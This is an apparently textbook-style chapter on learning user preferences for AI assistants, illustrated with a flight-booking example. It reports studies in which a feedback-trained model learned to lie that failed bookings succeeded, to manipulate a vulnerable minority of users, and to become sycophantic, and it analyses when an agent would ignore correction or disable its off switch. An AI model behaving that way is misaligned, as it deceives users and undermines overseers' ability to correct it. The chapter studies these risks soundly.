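*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to manipulate users for approval. The researchers started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down before starting the next round. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, advice about risky actions and politics.

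In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to discourage the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. A user who gave a thumbs-up after the lie was sincerely rating what they could see.

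For the therapy conversations, the researchers also tried a more realistic mixture of users. Only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users, even when the descriptions didn't make their gullibility explicit, and gave appropriate advice to the other 98%. Personalisation made this manipulation possible, because a model that encouraged everyone would have lost more approval from the majority than it gained from the minority. The manipulation would barely show in an average over all users.

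The remedies tried worked only partly. Making standard safety examples up to 75% of the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The manipulative models' scores on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little or not at all.

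The experiment shows that, through ordinary training, an assistant can learn to identify and manipulate a small group of users whose feedback rewards manipulation, if such a group exists. It doesn't show how common such users are or how often a deployed assistant would manipulate them, because all of the users were simulated and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies.

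#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

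The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also suspected changes to the model's memory and training data, so its account doesn't show that ratings alone caused the problem.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. OpenAI's release process had no separate test for sycophancy at the time.

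In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users come to regret a flattering answer, but it won't help when the flattery permanently changes how they see things.

#### Findings since the withdrawal

Later studies found that people often do prefer sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated the sycophantic responses as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use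 it again.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up rates in real conversations with an AI assistant. Conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of positive ratings than average. When the distortion had actually happened, the share was well below average for value judgements and actions, but still above average for beliefs. This may be because users notice when they have acted against their own interests, but have no reason to complain about a false belief they have accepted. These are correlations in ratings that users chose to give, so they can't establish what caused the difference.

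Researchers disagree about how much preference training is to blame for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that it amplifies biases in human feedback. Its experiments measured how far these biases tilted a learned reward, and this tilt predicted which way the model's behaviour would drift. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of fully open training processes and found that most of it arose before preference training, when the models learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. The paper also objects that blaming users' preferences distracts from developers' decisions.

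Earlier evidence is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any preference training and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which later training made sycophancy worse.

These findings are compatible, because a model can learn sycophancy from ordinary text and then become more sycophantic through learning from users' approval. An assistant that keeps learning from its users will flatter them more if they rate flattering replies higher, so where it first learned to flatter matters less.

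### When engagement isn't enjoyment

Many services learn from *engagement*, such as clicks and time spent, instead of asking for ratings. They treat each further item a user looks at as a choice to see more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

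Their model gives a user two systems. An impulsive one reacts only to the current item, while a considered one thinks about the whole session. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the considered system still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item hooks the impulsive system, in which case the user goes on to the next one regardless. The authors call *p* the content's *moreishness*. If an item is worth *v* on average while the user still wants more, and the user could have spent the same time on something worth *W*, the expected length and net benefit of a session are

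$$\mathbb{E}[\text{items}] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{benefit}] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those they saw only because they couldn't stop. A user who expects a negative benefit doesn't open the app.

Suppose the traveller has an app that shows an endless feed of flight deals, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1:

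| Probability of wanting more, *q* | Moreishness, *p* | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |

As the feed becomes more moreish, the traveller looks at more deals and benefits less, until they delete the app. A designer who watched only session length would see steady improvement until the traveller suddenly left. That designer also couldn't tell the two nine-item sessions apart, although one is worth seven times as much to the traveller as the other.

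Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to maximise the user's welfare, so the failure comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed. It can happen even if the user's preferences stay the same. The loop makes the mistake worse, because a platform that takes longer sessions as a sign of enjoyment will keep selecting increasingly moreish content. Moreish content isn't always bad, since it may also be worth more to the considered system. Kleinberg and colleagues treat that system's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a case of privileged reward in Carroll and colleagues' terms.

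#### What users say they want to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

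The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets than when tweets appear in chronological order, so a designer looking only at behaviour would have concluded that users liked the algorithm's choices.

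Comparing the algorithm's selections with recent tweets from the accounts each user follows helps rule out the explanation that people simply follow angry accounts. The researchers also ranked the collected tweets by what users said they valued. This ranking reduced anger and hostility but may have shown people more tweets that agreed with their existing views.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange their own news feeds. These feeds overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did. Even a noisy measure of what people say they want should match their arrangements better than chance, and engagement did not. The participants' feeds contained a similar amount of news from across the political divide, so letting people choose did not create the echo chambers that some researchers expect.

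Stated preferences can mislead too. When researchers ask someone to arrange a news feed, that person may choose articles they think they ought to read, then find them dull at the end of a working day. If stated preferences and clicks disagree, a designer shouldn't assume that the clicks are more accurate.

### Shaping answers on purpose

Designers can also influence people deliberately during elicitation. In the delivery-game experiments, for example, people were encouraged to judge segments by summed reward or by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people turn their reward function into answers, without changing the reward function itself. This distinction is reasonable in the game, where the researchers assigned the rewards and knew them. With a real user, a designer can't directly check that only the answers have changed.

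Even in the game, influencing people didn't always work as intended. Training people to sum rewards changed their answers as planned, yet agents learned worse reward functions from those answers than from untrained participants' answers. The researchers attributed this to the ambiguity left by comparisons based on summed rewards. In another version, tunnels sent the van to random places, and one group was asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question was meant to make people judge paths by how much they improved the van's expected score, but it moved their answers significantly toward regret instead. Each group had ten people.

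Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of answers, since each gives the agent information the other doesn't. If the agent records which question each answer came from, it can learn from both without pushing people toward a single way of judging.

An agent can legitimately shape a user's answers by clarifying what they are judging, as long as it doesn't favour one of the options. "Which first leg is the better decision?" leaves the traveller free to choose either, while "Wouldn't you rather arrive rested?" pushes them toward the expensive one. The traveller should also know why the assistant phrases the question this way, and the designer shouldn't profit from a particular answer.

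Choices between complete trips from the same place offer a partial check on whether training has changed what the traveller wants. When no chance is involved, summed reward and regret rank these trips the same way, so training the traveller to use one or the other should not change the choices. If it does, the training may also have changed what they want.

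## Acting on an uncertain estimate and checking it

After the traveller picks Flight 2, the assistant gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.64 and 0.31 to the price-minded, time-minded and balanced types. So far, it has always booked the flight with the highest expected reward under such a posterior. Other decision rules can lead to a different flight from the same posterior.

### Three decision rules

| Flight | Reward if price-minded | Reward if time-minded | Reward if balanced | Expected reward | Worst case | Maximum regret |
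|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

An assistant that maximises expected reward books Flight 2. One that follows the *maximin* rule books the flight with the best worst case, Flight 3, which gives even a time-minded traveller a reward of 0.50.

*Minimax regret* also leads to Flight 3. Regret here means how much less a traveller gets from a flight than from the best flight on the list for their type. Flight 3 costs a price-minded traveller 0.30, a time-minded one 0.40 and a balanced one 0.05, so its maximum regret is 0.40. The agent picks the option *a* that achieves

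$$\min_a \max_r \left[ \max_{a'} r(a') - r(a) \right]$$

where *r* ranges over the reward functions that are still possible.

Maximising expected reward makes sense when the assistant trusts its probabilities and makes many bookings of similar importance, because gains on most trips outweigh losses on a few. Maximin makes sense when a booking would be disastrous under one possible preference, for instance if the traveller might have a severe nut allergy and one airline serves nuts. Minimax regret suits a designer who knows the range of what the user might want but can't justify assigning probabilities within that range. It guarantees that no other choice would have been better by more than a known amount.

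Maximin can be too cautious. Say the list has only two flights, one scoring 0.9 for cheapness and 0.2 for shortness, and the other scoring 0.3 for both. Maximin picks the second flight because its worst score is 0.3 instead of 0.2, even though a traveller who cares only about price would lose 0.6. Minimax regret picks the first flight, which is never more than 0.1 worse than the other.

But minimax regret depends on flights that the assistant won't book. If Flight 1 sells out, Flight 3 becomes the best option for a price-minded traveller, so the maximum regret of Flight 2 falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The maximum regret of Flight 3 stays at 0.40, so the assistant switches from Flight 3 to Flight 2. This switch violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, much like the dinner guest's choice with the apples.

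Both cautious rules also ignore how probable each type is. They lead to Flight 3 even if only one traveller in a million is price-minded, so a designer would normally drop very improbable types before applying them. After three business trips, the price-minded type has a probability of 0.05%. If the designer drops every type below 1%, all three rules lead to Flight 2, and the assistant again books the wrong flight for the holiday. If the designer keeps the type, an assistant using either cautious rule books Flight 3, which is worth 0.6 to the traveller on holiday instead of 0.3. But it also books Flight 3 on every business trip, where that flight is worth 0.5 to a time-minded traveller instead of 0.9.

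### Asking until the possible loss is small

A designer can also use minimax regret to choose questions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each action in each state. The agent finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, then asks whether one of the rewards is above the midpoint of its range. To decide which reward to ask about, it considers how wide each range is and how often the action occurs in that state under its own policy or under the policy that could outperform it by the most. The user can answer each question as a standard gamble.

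In the choice between flights C and D, suppose an hour is worth between €30 and €100 to the traveller. C could be up to €80 worse than D, and D up to €60 worse than C, so the assistant prefers D. It then asks whether an hour is worth at least €65. If so, D is certainly the better flight. If not, the assistant books C, which can now be at most €10 worse than D. Either answer leaves half the original range, but the remaining uncertainty has little or no effect on this booking.

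The same thing happened in Regan and Boutilier's simulations. On 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent found a policy it could prove optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. In another problem, with 900 state-action pairs, the agent divided computing resources between two servers. After 200 questions, the maximum regret was close to zero, and the agent had asked about only 12% of the pairs. When it used maximin to choose its questions, it asked about 68% of the pairs and its policies were worse.

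The guarantee holds only if the user answers correctly, as the simulated users always did. If the traveller values an hour at €70 but mistakenly answers no to €65, the assistant books C and calculates a maximum loss of €10 when the real loss is €20. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

### Instructions written for other conditions

Instead of answering questions, the traveller could write down a rule, such as choosing the flight with the lowest total when each hour of travel adds €50 to the fare. Suppose they had short European trips in mind, on which every flight lands during the day. They now need to fly to another continent, and the flight with the lowest total, by €80, lands at four in the morning. The rule has no penalty for landing at that hour, perhaps only because the traveller never thought about it.

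Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward function as evidence about the conditions its author had in mind. They assume that a designer with the true reward function *r*\* writes down the function *r̃* with probability

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[ r^*(\tau) \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{M} \right]\right)$$

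where *M̃* stands for those conditions and τ is a trajectory that an agent following *r̃* would produce in them. So people tend to write rules that work well where they expect to use them. A traveller who doesn't mind night arrivals and one who would pay €200 to avoid them are equally likely to write the same rule for European trips. Reading the rule therefore doesn't change the assistant's probabilities for the two.

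Knowing this doesn't by itself make the assistant careful. If it assigns a 10% probability to the user disliking night arrivals, the expected advantage of the night flight is 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 120, or €60, so it books that flight. Maximising expected reward is equivalent to maximising the average of the possible reward functions, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning instead.

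They tested this in a grid world where a robot's designer had considered dirt, grass and a target, but not lava. An agent that took the stated reward literally could drive through the lava. The cautious agent mostly avoided it, because reward functions with a heavy penalty for lava fitted the designer's choice equally well. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for all the terrain in training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The cautious agent headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal agent could then meet lava that the classifier had labelled as the target. The cautious agent had to infer the designer's wishes from the labels instead of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to work out how uncertain to be.

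An agent like this avoids everything new, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and expect that the agent will need to ask the designer about such cases. They ran their tests without human designers and assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of features.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and the choice can change the decision. If the daytime flight counts as zero, the night flight scores €80 or −€120, so the assistant books the daytime flight to avoid the possible loss. If the night flight counts as zero, the daytime flight scores −€80 or €120, so the assistant books the night flight. In the grid world, measuring rewards against the average behaviour in the training conditions worked best. Minimax regret doesn't depend on the reference point, because the maximum regret is €120 for the night flight and €80 for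 the daytime one wherever the designer puts zero.

A designer can also write a separate reward function for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these functions, treating each as evidence about the reward the designer intends. This made the designers' work easier and gave better results than writing one function for all the environments.

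### Learning and acting as one problem

In all of these methods, the agent takes the user's choice or instruction as given and then works out what to do. In an *assistance game*, the user and the agent act together and receive the same reward, but only the user knows the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known definition. The shared reward gives the user a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

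In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples, and two staples are worth 1.02 to them, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But if they make two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each, they signal that they value both, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Under the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

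In principle, the agent can solve such a game as a partially observable decision problem in which the reward function is part of the hidden state. It needs to remember only the current state and its posterior, not everything the user has done. Once the user stops providing evidence, the agent's best policy is to maximise expected reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed and relaxes the assumption that the user is rational.

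However, the best pair of policies requires both players to know the same code. Someone who doesn't know it will probably make two staples at θ = 0.49. A robot that expects to be taught will then infer that θ is below 0.45 and make 90 staples. Milli and Dragan found with their coloured tiles that even people who are trying to teach don't do so consistently.

### Why an uncertain agent accepts correction

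Suppose the assistant is considering a booking that has a 75% chance of being worth €80 to the traveller and a 25% chance of costing them €120. If it books at once, the expected gain is €30. If it proposes the booking first and the traveller always decides correctly, the booking goes ahead only when it is worth €80, which raises the expected gain to €60.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to shutdown. A robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person is rational and the robot is unsure whether its plan is good for them, letting them decide is strictly better than either alternative. The robot accepts shutdown because it treats the person's decision as information about what they want.

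This reason weakens if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the traveller judges the proposed booking correctly with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 60*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is more than €30 only if *p* is above two thirds. If the assistant is 99% sure that the booking is good, *p* has to be above 98.5%, so the assistant has a reason to ignore anyone who is wrong more than about one time in 67. Ignoring the person can be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

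They also derive a general formula. If the agent's estimate of the plan's value *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from letting the person decide is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \, P(\text{correction})$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with *U*. A correction is any decision that overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on the plan's value. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if corrections were random, like power cuts.

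An agent chooses badly when it is too uncertain about what the user prefers, so a designer can't solve the problem by maximizing its uncertainty. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the harm from adding more uncertainty grew with the number of actions available.

The argument is weakest when the agent has the wrong model of the user. After the three business trips, for example, the traveller had to correct the assistant four times before it stopped booking Flight 2 for holidays. An assistant that could overrule corrections whenever it expected a better result would have overruled the first three, though the traveller was right each time. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves such errors to future work. It also notes that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn more, and then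 decide whether to continue.

Uncertainty about the user's preferences is therefore a useful additional reason for an agent to accept correction, but it shouldn't be the only one. If the traveller's refusal is supposed to be final, the designer should make the agent obey it however confident the agent is about what the traveller prefers.

### Assistance games at scale

The assistance games in early studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant can also place and break blocks, and has to infer the plan from what the person does. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct change and lose 1 for each wrong one.

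With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person and compared eight ways of simulating one. Models based on the assumption that people build nearly optimally predicted real players' actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted much better but built too slowly. A model combining imitation and planning predicted nearly as well as imitation alone and built at a human pace, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

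With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, which had learned by imitating an expert human helper, built only 3% and saved the person four actions. In the user study, participants practised building a house, then built it again alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

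These results show that an agent can learn and help at the same time in a fairly complicated task. But the participants were copying a fixed plan, and every block was either right or wrong. People planning a holiday often haven't decided what they want, and the assistant may have to help them find out.

### Planning for differences between users

An agent that serves many people must also plan for how much their preferences vary. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) considers a ride-sharing platform that assigns drivers to riders. Drivers don't always take the recommended route, so a rider's waiting time depends on what the driver prefers. The method learns how the features of each road affect the whole distribution of drivers' preferences, using only the share of drivers who took each road. The platform then simulates many possible sets of preferences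 and picks the assignment with the best average outcome across the worst 5% of them.

Their main measure is *post-decision surprise*, the squared difference between the expected cost the platform predicted and the true expected cost. They tested the method on synthetic road networks with features it hadn't seen in training. Its average surprise was 2.4 to 114 times lower than that of a platform that knew drivers' true average preferences but ignored the variation, and 1.6 to 25 times lower than that of the leading risk-averse methods. The risk-averse methods rarely made drivers late but often made them early, which suggests that these methods were too cautious.

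Because the measure squares the gap between prediction and result, a 114-fold reduction means the typical gap shrank about elevenfold. Low surprise doesn't guarantee good service, since a platform that correctly predicts long waits also has low surprise. All the drivers were simulated, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to real ones.

### Checking the estimate

No decision rule can make up for an estimate that is wrong in a way the agent hasn't considered, so the designer has to test the estimate itself. It makes sense to start with checks that need only recorded choices, then move to checks that take the user's time, and finally to checks that have to wait for results.

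The designer should first test the agent on choices it did not learn from, as Dong and colleagues did when they tested their flight assistant on a final choice after five that it had seen. The designer should also hold back whole contexts. After two business trips, the assistant gives Flight 2 a probability of 71% on the third, and the traveller picks it. It gives the same 71% for the holiday, when the true probability is below 7%. Testing only on business trips would not reveal this error. Errors can also build up over a sequence even when the agent predicts single choices well. In Minecraft, the imitation model that best predicted players' next actions finished only 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Prediction also can't separate two explanations that fit every recorded trip, such as a dislike of long flights and a dislike of stops.

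The designer can next test *calibration*, meaning whether the user picks an option about 80% of the time when the agent gives it a probability of 80%. If they pick it only 30 times out of 50, the agent is overconfident, perhaps because β is too high. The designer should check each context separately, because overconfidence about holidays can cancel out underconfidence about business trips. One traveller may not book enough trips for this check. Even if the true rate is 80%, they would pick the option six or fewer times out of ten about 12% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't show that the agent knows much about the user, because an agent that always predicts the average traveller's choices can be perfectly calibrated.

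The third check is to offer menus that separate features that have always occurred together. Flights C and D did this for travel time and stops, and the same approach works for circumstances. If every business trip was on a weekday, the assistant can ask which flight the traveller would want if they were paying for a weekday trip themselves. This catches a preference that the agent has attached to the wrong feature, but not one that depends on something missing from the agent's list of features. The traveller's answer about an imaginary trip may also differ from what they would do on a real one.

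A user can often point out a missing feature once they see what the assistant has inferred. The assistant could write, "You seem willing to pay about €40 to save an hour, on both work trips and holidays. Is that right?" The traveller may reply that their employer paid for the work trips, or that they book late because they put things off. It helps to show a few flights that the assistant would book based on this estimate, since most people don't know what an hour is worth to them. But users may accept any plausible description, or describe the person they would like to be. If the assistant is a language model, the designer also has to check that the correction changes later bookings, because a model's stated ratings don't always match what it uses to choose.

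After the trip, the assistant can ask whether the traveller would want the same booking again. This catches choices that people regret, including those they made in a hurry or because of a decoy. The question has to be about the decision, because a sensible booking can still turn out badly through bad luck. The traveller also never experiences the flight they didn't take. This check doesn't catch manipulation that has changed what the traveller wants.

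Finally, the designer should repeat all of this at intervals, because an estimate that was right last year may be wrong after a back injury or a new job. The designer should compare new results with both the earliest and the most recent ones. Otherwise, a slow change can pass every check, since the user's answers and the agent's estimate move together. Occasionally showing the traveller a list that the assistant hasn't filtered also helps. Repetition shows that preferences have changed, but the designer still has to find out whether the agent caused the change and whether the user welcomes it.

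When a check fails, the agent should become less certain of its estimate in the affected contexts. Until it has better evidence, it can ask the user more often or switch to minimax regret over all the types.

### Whether preferences are the right target

An agent could pass every check on its predictions and still not know what is good for the user. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that researchers should stop treating preferences as basic when explaining what human values consist of, how we learn about them, and what an AI system ought to do. It calls the approach it rejects *preferentist*, a term that covers several related views.

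The objection is worth taking seriously partly because people usually have reasons for their preferences. Say a traveller always takes a nonstop flight before a job interview because they want to arrive rested. If the interview moves online, a friend would ask whether they still need to travel. An assistant that has learned only how much they dislike stops will book another nonstop. Preferences can also be harmful. A traveller might choose overnight flights every week, say afterwards that they were happy with them, and slowly ruin their health. The assistant would predict each booking correctly, but its predictions would show no sign of the harm.

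Defenders of preference learning can reply that choices are evidence about what is good for a person, even if satisfying someone's preferences isn't the same as doing them good. An assistant that acted on its own idea of the traveller's good would need evidence for that idea too, and the traveller would find it harder to correct. People also tend to know better than their assistant which flight suits them, and a mistake usually does little harm.

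This reply is convincing for most flights. It is weaker when the choices are addictive or the harm comes slowly, because the user may never report a problem. Asking for considered judgements helps, but someone still has to decide which judgements count, and more data about choices won't answer that question. For the weekly overnight flights, the assistant should probably mention the health risk once, offer a daytime alternative, and then book what the traveller asks for.
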